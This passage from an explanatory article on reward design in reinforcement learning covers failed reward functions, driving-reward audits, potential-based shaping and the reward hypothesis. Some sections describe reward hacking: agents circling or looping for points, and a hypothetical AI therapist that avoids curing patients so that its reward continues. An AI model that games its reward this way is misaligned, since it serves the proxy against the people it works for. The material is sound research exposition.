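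The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it scored as high on the metric as any policy could, so luck and slow learning did not affect the comparison. The food and water moved between training runs, and the reward was supposed to work wherever they were. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners with a short path between them, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. So 53% of the participants had written a reward function that failed to encode the task.

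The discount factors may be partly to blame, because the check used the one each participant had chosen. Participants could also easily miss a fault. Each training run used one random layout, so a reward function might work in every layout a participant saw and still fail in another.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

One participant, P25, explained the reward values while choosing them. P25 gave 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. P25 thought avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being fed but thirsty got −0.35. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible.

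A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the study's smaller grid, and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way there.

- The walk to the food takes nine steps at 0.3 each, for a total of 2.7.
- The agent then eats for ten steps on average before thirst arrives. Nine of them earn 1, and the last earns −0.35, for a total of 8.65.
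- The walk back takes nine steps at −1 each, for a total of −9.

The whole trip earns 2.35 over 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. On the metric, the trip scores 10 and drinking scores 0.

Another participant, P23, chose less extreme reward values, and whether they work depends on the layout. The table compares the same lucky trip with staying at the water for the same number of steps.

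| | Metric | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trip to food nine steps away (28 steps) | 10 | 2.35 | 13.55 |
| Drinking for 28 steps | 0 | 8.4 | 14 |

P23's reward makes drinking slightly better than eating when the food is nine steps away. When the food is three steps away, a lucky trip takes 16 steps and earns 10.85, while drinking for 16 steps earns 8. Booth and colleagues computed the best policies and likewise found that P23's reward was valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones. They see such partial failures as a reason to treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, an idea known as inverse reward design.

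Both mistakes came from rating how good each state is, although the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode. A small positive reward for a state that the agent can stay in can outweigh a large reward elsewhere if the agent loses reward on the way there. Among the participants, 83% described choosing numbers by rating states, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that some states come up more often than others. P23, one of the 30%, warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent gather reward at the water, but submitted a reward function that included that reward.

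Booth and colleagues conclude that rating states was the main cause of the invalid rewards. They base this on what participants said while working, and the study had no comparison group that learned to think about totals instead. Rating states also doesn't always lead to an invalid reward. If 25 of the 30 participants rated states and 14 submitted valid rewards, at least nine did both.

The participants were 17 PhD students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify as an expert, so more experienced designers might do better. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to set, and designers usually can't compute the best policy to check their work. The study covers one grid world with a known metric, so the 53% failure rate is not an estimate for reward design in general.

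### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Tuning by trial and error can also produce a reward function that works well only with the algorithm and settings the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

To measure it, they took 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. They ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent fed over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. If good reward functions were good in every setting, the two rankings would largely agree.

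They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they agree on none. Changing the discount factor between 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 gave τ values from 0.04 to 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. At τ = 0.12, the rankings from two settings put a pair of reward functions in the same order only about 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

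They also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions from the sessions with participants. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had values between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth, PPO and A2C, which are related methods, had a value of 0.25. All 107 reward functions encoded the task in easy layouts, so the disagreement can't come only from rewards that were plainly wrong.

Some of the differences were very large. The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] gave an average of 232,055 fed steps out of a million with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with A2C. The researchers repeated this comparison with 30 more runs and again found a clear difference.

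The near-zero correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. An average over ten runs is noisy, and noise pulls a rank correlation towards zero even if the underlying rankings agree. The score also counts fed steps throughout training, so it rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy. A reward function could rank low in one setting because the agent learned slowly, even if the agent would eventually have learned a good policy.

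The best reward functions in these tests were often very simple. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the metric itself. For Q-learning with γ = 0.99, the best of the 5,196 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which ranks all policies in the same order as the metric because every episode has the same length. Many of the participants' hints therefore added risk without much benefit, although on a harder task an agent might never learn from the metric alone.

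The participants' choices also showed signs of overfitting. Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. This may not have been a mistake, since participants only had to do well with their own algorithm and settings. But when researchers compare algorithms, a reward function tuned for one of them gives it an unfair advantage.

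### Rewards for self-driving cars

Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, but designers make similar mistakes in rewards for practical tasks. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, including every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the full reward function, usually by writing to the researchers.

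They then applied eight checks, most of which a designer can carry out without training an agent.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe hints | The reward includes advice on how to drive, with no guarantee that the advice is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used hints, 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has a higher return | 7 of 9 |
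| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained agents repeat a bad behaviour that raises their return | One known case, a car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as crashes and repair costs | No count |
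| Trial and error | Designers tune the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the ending rules or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on the top four rows as a fault in the reward function and a failure on the bottom four as a reason to look more closely.

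The hints rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping the steering straight and not changing lanes. Each is usually good driving, but there are exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers the reviewers studied closely used hints, and none of the eight kept them separate from the reward for the outcome. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a car drove badly because it had not learned enough or because the reward encouraged it to.

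Deciding what counts as a hint takes judgment, since a paper rarely states the true goal of driving. Comparing two specific drives is easier. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that the reviewers could test gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

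Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 if it crashes. Crashing halfway gives 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked gives 0. Parking scores higher than crashing halfway only if the penalty exceeds 5. A designer who thinks 3 is a large penalty compared with the reward for one kilometre is rating single events, much as P25 rated single states.

### How much risk a reward allows

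Even if a reward function ranks the parked car above the crash, it may allow far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the point at which the return from staying parked equals the average return from driving. If p is the share of trips that succeed and G is the return of each outcome, this happens when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

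The reward favours driving for any car that succeeds more often than this. Since p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and a crash happens halfway through a trip, the distance driven per crash at this point is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

With a crash penalty of 100 in the made-up example, G(crash) = 5 − 100 = −95 and p = 95/105, or about 90%. That is 9.5 successful trips per crash, or 100 kilometres per crash. Whenever each kilometre earns 1 and parking earns 0, driving breaks even when the number of kilometres per crash equals the crash penalty. A designer who wants at most one crash per 100,000 kilometres therefore needs a penalty of at least 100,000.

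None of the nine reward functions came close to a realistic standard. The reviewers compared them with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that estimate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and the reviewers say it shouldn't have to meet a real-world standard.

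These results describe the reward functions, not how the trained cars drove. The reviewers added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers had trained with it. Discounting usually makes a late crash count for less relative to the distance already covered, so including it would be unlikely to fix many of the rewards. The review is also a few years old, and most of the papers were research on simulated driving, where a crash hurts nobody. Researchers may have deliberately set a low crash penalty to help the car learn.

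However, if the crash penalty is 100,000 and a half-trained car crashes on one trip in 100, it averages about −990 per trip and would do better to stay parked. That leaves it in the same trap as the robot that learned to break cups. In this example, driving scores higher than staying parked only once about 99.99% of trips succeed.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that the reward for the task shouldn't change to suit a car that can't drive yet. A penalty low enough to keep a beginner driving will be too low for a skilled driver. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, designers can set the true penalty to reflect real-world risk, train with a much smaller one at first, and gradually raise it to the true value, so that the car ends up training on the reward people want.

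The reply is persuasive about what a reward function should specify, but the review doesn't test the schedule. The car's crash rate has to fall at least as fast as the penalty rises. In the made-up example, raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 before the car can drive 1,000 kilometres without a crash would make parking the better choice again.

Trial and error can help designers remove obvious failures. The reviewers found no driving agents with failures as blatant as the boat's, and they suggest that designers had probably seen such behaviour and tuned it away. But this tuning leaves faults that don't show up in the tests. Knox and colleagues think trial and error is appropriate for a hint that the designer keeps separate from the task reward. They also accept it when designers learn from an agent's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend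 using one reward function to define the task and another to help a particular algorithm learn it.

### When a means becomes an end

The bicycle, the boat and the agent at the water all earned reward for something useful mainly as a means to something else. Getting closer to a goal is a means of reaching it, and drinking is a means of being able to eat. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for such steps can do a lot of harm.

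Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move to the goal, where it earns a large reward M before returning to the common state. The task never ends, and the aim is to maximize average reward per step.

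Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The best policy always keeps moving and averages

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.99/1.02 ≈ 0.97 per step

Now suppose a designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. This is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An agent that keeps moving averages about 1.03 per step on the new reward, since it spends so much time waiting in the common state. An agent that stays in the intermediate state gets 5 per step. Staying therefore scores higher on the designer's reward, but it earns −1 per step on the true reward, the worst possible result. In this example, staying scores higher than moving whenever the designer's reward for the intermediate state is above about 0.99.

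The paper's theorem describes the mistake as a mixture of two quantities. One is the true reward of each state. The other is the state's value, which here means how much future reward, above the long-run average, the agent can expect from that state under the best policy. Ignoring changes of scale and added constants, the flawed reward is

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion between them. The theorem states that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent will do as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

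With the numbers above, the intermediate state's reward is 1 lower than the common state's, but its value is about 97 higher, almost matching the goal's, which is 99 higher. A mixture of 3% value and 97% true reward gives the intermediate state about 1.9 more than the common state, which is already more than the agent can average by going round to the goal.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable. High-reward states must be hard to visit often, and some of the states that lead to them must earn little true reward and be easy to revisit. The boat and bicycle examples meet both conditions. The boat can finish a race only once, but it can hit the targets in the lagoon repeatedly because they reappear. The bicycle can approach its goal any number of times if it never arrives.

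The same confusion can enter a learned reward function. People often choose an option for what they expect to follow from it, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose between single steps in this way, a common method of fitting rewards to their choices can learn each state's value instead of its reward. They also point to an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

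They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A system that earned reward for each short success might keep setting one-minute exercises indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming and the reward would end.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect that real reward functions will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value, and they leave a more general result to future work. Rewarding a means to the goal doesn't always cause trouble. If the agent in their example couldn't stay in the intermediate state, it would pass through once on each trip to the goal, and a bonus there would not change the best policy. But a bonus each time the cup robot lifts the cup is risky, because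 the robot can put the cup down and lift it again.

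## Can hints be added without changing the task?

Rewarding the cup robot for lifting the cup is safe if the robot loses the same amount whenever it puts the cup down. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general rule, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. On top of the task reward, a move from state s to state s′ then earns

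F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0 with the cup on the table, 3 with the cup in the gripper and 6 with the cup in the air. Without discounting, gripping the cup adds 3 to the reward, lifting it adds another 3, and putting it back on the table subtracts 6. The hints add up to zero however many times the robot repeats this cycle. The same rule would have stopped the simulated bicycle from gaining reward by riding in circles.

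### Why the hints cancel

With discounting, the hints from the first three steps of an episode add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same thing happens over any number of steps n, which gives

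return with hints = return without hints + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The hints therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too, because a policy whose return is 2 below the best without hints is still 2 below the best with them.

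The name comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with forces such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two places depends on the end points, not the route.

Klassen uses potentials to fix the row of five positions, where a bonus of 3 for each forward move let an agent gain reward by going back and forth forever. The first four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move between them now gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move gives −1 − 3 = −4, so going back and forth once gives a total of −2, the same as without hints.

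Individual hints on a loop can still be positive. If a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.99, an agent standing still there earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. Over an endless episode, these hints add up to a discounted total of 10, but every other policy from the same state also collects 10 in hints. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee is that no policy can raise its total by looping, which is weaker than saying that loops earn no hints.

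The guarantee also means that potential-based hints don't correct mistakes in the task reward. They would not have made the racing boat finish its course, because circling already earned a higher score than finishing.

### Are potentials the only safe hints?

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an added reward can't be written in terms of potentials, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. Potential-based rewards are therefore the only added rewards certain to be safe when the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to new states or about the task reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless, but it adds no guidance.

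A hint of another form may still be safe in the one task the designer cares about. For example, a bonus for gripping the cup does no harm if the gripper can close only once per episode and every sensible policy has to close it. But the designer has to know this about the task, whereas potential-based hints are safe without such knowledge.

Knowing that some moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall, doesn't necessarily give a designer more safe hints to choose from. Jenner and colleagues prove that potentials are still the only hints that are safe in every task consistent with this knowledge, provided it doesn't rule out that the agent can choose which of the possible next states it reaches.

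### When the episode ends

In an episode that stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. It depends on the final state, which the agent can influence.

Suppose a walking robot has to reach a goal beside a ledge, and the designer sets potentials by closeness to the goal, with 0 at the start and 9 at the ledge. A fall from the ledge ends the episode with a task reward of −5, and rewards are not discounted. The robot's return is 0 if it stays at the start until time runs out, and should be −5 if it walks to the ledge and falls. But after the fall the robot is still lying close to the goal, so the final state also has a potential of 9. The return for falling becomes −5 + 9 − 0 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying at the start. Reaching the goal may still score highest, but a robot that can't reach it yet will learn to walk to the ledge and fall.

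Setting the potential of the final state to zero fixes this. The robot still earns 9 on the walk to the ledge, but the fall now gives −5 + 0 − 9 = −14, so the total is −5 again. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works for any number of endings. He had earlier suggested giving no hint on the last step, and he explains why that fails. In the ledge example, the robot would keep the 9 it earned on the way and lose only 5 in the fall, for a total of 4 again.

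Endings that count as successes can cause the same problem. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a goal with no reward and a potential of 1,000. It prefers the second goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The zero potential applies only to an episode that ends in a given state, and the state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

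Grześ applies the rule to episodes that a time limit cuts short, which is correct if the program treats the limit as a real ending. If the program treats it as an interruption, the potential should keep its usual value. The program's estimate of the final state's value already includes the deduction for leaving that state, so the agent should also receive the matching hint for arriving there.

The final potential also explains why adding a constant to every reward is harmless in an endless task but risky in one that can end. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). For a survival bonus of 1 per step at γ = 0.99, this potential is −100. If the final state must have a potential of zero, the bonus on the last step has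 to be 0 − (−100) = 100, the discounted total the agent would have collected by continuing forever. An ordinary survival bonus gives only 1 on that step, so it rewards the agent for prolonging the task.

The drawback of the zero rule is that every failed episode has the same return if the task rewards only reaching the goal. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that a robot that comes within a step of the goal before time runs out receives the same return as one that never moved. An algorithm that compares whole episodes therefore learns nothing from the hints until it reaches the goal.

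They avoid this problem by training two learners on the same experience. The first chooses the actions and receives the hints without the zero rule, so it may learn a biased policy. The second receives only the task reward, and they keep its policy. They prove that the second learner converges to the best policy with enough experience, provided that the algorithm can learn from actions another policy chose and that the first learner keeps trying every action.

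### What makes a potential useful

Since hints from a fixed potential cancel over an episode, any benefit must come from their effect during learning. Wiewiora (2003) identified that effect for simple algorithms that keep a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. An agent that starts with estimates of zero and receives hints makes the same updates as one that receives no hints but starts with each estimate equal to the state's potential. The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. So a potential works like a first guess at how good each state is, which experience then corrects. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this equivalence holds for neural networks.

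The best potential would be each state's true value under the best policy, although a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. With this potential, the best action in every state earns zero on average and every other action earns less, so the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead.

Designers therefore need an approximation. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid world where each move gives a reward of −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that an agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per move, so a state ten squares from the goal gets a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5. Cipollone and colleagues instead solve a simplified version of the task, such as a map that records only which room the robot is in, and use the values from that solution as potentials. Both approaches require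 knowledge of the task, and many people would find it easier to say that an action is good than to assign a number to every state.

The size of the potentials also matters. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0. If the state next to the goal has a potential of 9, the final step earns 1 + 0 − 9 = −8. The total is correct, but the agent's first success strongly discourages it from repeating that step until its other estimates catch up. Müller and Kudenko calculate that with these rewards and starting estimates of zero, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1, so that the agent favors stepping into the goal from the start but not stepping into any other ending.

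Their experiments show how much the starting estimates matter, even with an ideal potential. The agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and the potential of each state was its true value. When every estimate started at 1 or −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. High estimates make every untried action look better than the ones the agent has tried, while low estimates make it stick with whatever it tried first. Starting at zero worked much faster, but performance took a while to settle. Starting 0.01 away from zero fixed that.

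Choosing good starting estimates is hard with a neural network, so they suggest adding a constant to all the potentials instead. This raises or lowers the reward for every ordinary step by a fixed amount without changing which states the designer prefers. But the potential of an ending has to stay at zero, so the step into it can earn a large bonus or penalty. The agent may then spend its early training looking for any way to end the episode, or avoiding all endings, including the goal.

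Discounting also causes a problem when potentials change gradually. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 gives a hint of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104, so the agent loses reward for making progress. From 50, the potential must rise by more than about 0.5 for the hint to be positive. Adding a constant to every potential can't fully solve this, because negative potentials give positive hints for small steps backwards.

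### Hints that change or fade

A designer may want to revise the potentials during training as it becomes clearer which states lead to success. This is safe if the agent loses exactly as much shaping reward on leaving a state as it gained on entering it. Suppose the potential for holding the cup in the air is 6 when the robot lifts it, and the designer then lowers it to 3. The robot must still lose 6 when it leaves that state, because otherwise it would keep 3 of the reward it gained.

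Bahrpeyma gives the general form as γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where k is the training step. The potential added when the agent enters a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves, so the sum cancels as before. This guarantees that the best policies stay the same, again provided that the potential is zero when an episode ends, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning.

The pairing is easy to break because many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent reached but not of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both to the current potential is consistent, but the agent then learns from rewards that keep changing.

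A less obvious failure occurred in a published method that let people give advice in any form, such as a reward of 1 for moving right or down in a grid. The method learned a potential for each action from that advice during training. Its designers claimed that the best policy would stay the same if all the potentials started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this was false. After the other terms cancel, the action's current potential remains, and because it is no longer zero once learning has begun, it can change which action is chosen. They worked out a correction, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning.

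They propose fading the hints out instead. The advice has full weight in the agent's choices at first, and that weight falls steadily to zero. The agent then learns from the task reward alone, so even bad advice can't change which policy is best. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with good advice and recovered from misleading advice. The guarantee covers only the agent's objective once the hints are gone, and the agent still needs enough training time and enough successes to learn the best policy.

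### Correcting hints one action at a time

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang et al., 2025) tested fading hints on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that agents struggle to score at all without extra rewards. The hint was a common exploration bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus can distract an agent, which may keep seeking danger because dangerous situations remain unfamiliar.

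The bonus was reduced to zero by the halfway point of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus ran out and never recovered. It apparently still needed the bonus to reach the places where it could score.

Methods that give the bonus and later subtract it did no better. One subtracts it at the last step of the episode, and because of discounting, the penalty must be far larger than the original bonus. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode takes a penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored a point, although the researchers ran each version only once. Subtracting each bonus one step later avoided such large penalties, but those agents still scored significantly less than agents with the plain bonus.

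The ADOPS method changes a hint only when it would reverse the order of two choices. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future hints. Suppose an action is worth 2 less in task reward than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, but 5 more in hints, so it looks 3 better overall. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 3 from the hint, which makes the action look slightly worse than usual. If the hints had been worth only 1 more, ADOPS would have left them alone. It also raises the hint when an action that is at least as good for the task would otherwise look worse.

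With potentials, the hints that follow each action in a state add up to the same total. ADOPS lets the totals differ as long as the best actions remain best, so it can use hints that no potential could produce. Forbes and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if the agent's estimates are accurate and the algorithm never settles on a policy that it could improve by changing one action. They also tried a version that phases in the corrections to the hints, because the estimates are poor early in training.

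Over 20 runs each, both versions scored significantly higher than the agents whose bonus faded. The gradual version also beat the plain exploration bonus (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence from a single game, but it suggests that keeping corrected hints can work better than removing them.

### Using hints without protecting the optimum

A guarantee about the best possible policy is of little use if the agent never gets close to that policy. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) therefore set a more practical target in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. Their method, HEPO, is meant to train an agent that does at least as well on the task as one trained only on the hints, which they call heuristic rewards.

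HEPO trains two policies side by side, each of which collects half the experience. One learns from the heuristic reward h alone. The other learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + h

where α is a weight of zero or more that the program adjusts during training. If the main policy earns less task reward than the heuristic policy, α goes up and the task reward counts for more. If it earns more, α comes down and the hints regain influence. The designer doesn't have to find the right balance by hand.

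The experiments compared HEPO with six alternatives on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method. The score is 0 for a robot that acts at random and 1 for the average result of training on the heuristic reward alone. Each reported score leaves out the best and worst quarter of the runs.

| What the agent trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
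| Task reward plus heuristic reward, fixed weights | 0.84 |
| Task reward plus heuristic reward, weight changing on a schedule | 0.70 |
| Task reward plus potential-based hints | 0.02 |
| Both rewards, aiming to match a policy trained on task reward only | 0.27 |
| Both rewards, aiming to match a policy trained on heuristic reward only (HEPO) | 1.13 |

The potential-based agents did barely better than chance, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. But the test was harsh, because they used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. Experts had tuned those rewards for an agent that adds them up at every step, and a good reward may be a poor estimate of how much a state is worth. The heuristic rewards can also depend on the action, which the original theorem doesn't cover. The result is good evidence against using an existing reward as the potential,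 but weaker evidence about potentials designed for the purpose.

HEPO isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. The changing weight pushes it towards matching the heuristic policy but doesn't ensure that it will, and HEPO had only a 62% chance of beating that policy in a given comparison. It also has to train two policies, which the researchers say could take too much memory for large language models.

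Another test of HEPO used hints from less experienced designers. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Training on these rewards alone gave an average score of 0.44, compared with 0.94 for HEPO. HEPO did significantly better with nine of the twelve rewards. Two of the students had put the wrong sign on the distance term, so their rewards increased as the arm moved away from the cabinet, and HEPO scored zero with both.

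## Can a user's goal always be written as a reward?

Potential-based hints don't change which behaviour earns the most task reward, so they help only if the task reward describes what the user wants. Much of the field assumes that such a reward always exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and how much of the past the reward function can use.

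### Two cups that shouldn't match

Most algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each one, the paper proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

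Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose a different action in each state. Suppose a robot puts one cup on the left of a table and then one on the right. Each can be red or blue, and the user wants one of each colour but doesn't mind which goes where. The state records only which side the robot is filling. If L is the reward for the left cup and R the reward for the right, the returns are as follows.

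| Left, right | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Yes | L(red) + γR(blue) |
| Blue, red | Yes | L(blue) + γR(red) |
| Red, red | No | L(red) + γR(red) |
| Blue, blue | No | L(blue) + γR(blue) |

The returns of the two acceptable tables add up to L(red) + L(blue) + γR(red) + γR(blue), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable tables scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the two sums would differ. So no choice of rewards can express this task, whatever the discount factor.

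A designer could still reward red on the left and blue on the right, and the trained robot would set an acceptable table. But if someone had already put a blue cup on the left, this reward would lead the robot to add another blue one. The theorem matters most when the user needs the reward to allow several good options. In another of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must never change it, and its state includes only its position.

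Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so requiring acceptable policies to have higher returns than unacceptable ones gives a set of linear inequalities that standard methods can solve. To use the algorithm, the designer has to know exactly how the environment works and which policies are acceptable. This is rarely realistic for a robot.

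The algorithm was tested on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these tests don't show how often real goals have no suitable reward.

### When the hypothesis holds

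In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) proved that a Markov reward can express a person's preferences exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. The preferences are between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The first four conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice.

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
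- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same if each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

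The standard theory's four conditions ensure that each history has a utility u, and that the person prefers gambles with a higher average utility. This is already enough to define a reward, since each step can earn the change in utility that it causes. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence. In symbols, it requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

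The utility of a history then equals r(t) + γ(t) × u(the rest), where r(t) is the reward for its first step. This is the usual formula for computing returns backwards, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

The user's preferences about the two cups violate this condition, which allows an earlier step to weaken a preference but not to reverse it. After a red cup on the left, the user prefers blue on the right, and after a blue cup, the user prefers red.

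Limits on behaviour can break independence. Suppose a courier robot should take the fast route as often as possible, but on no more than half of its trips. Taking it on half of the trips is better than taking it on all of them, which is forbidden. Mixing each plan equally with one that never uses the fast route reduces the shares to a quarter and a half, so the mix containing the forbidden plan is now the better one. Bowling and colleagues give an equivalent numerical example. With a fixed reward for each kind of trip, the return changes linearly with the share of fast trips, so no such reward can make a half-and-half policy the only best one.

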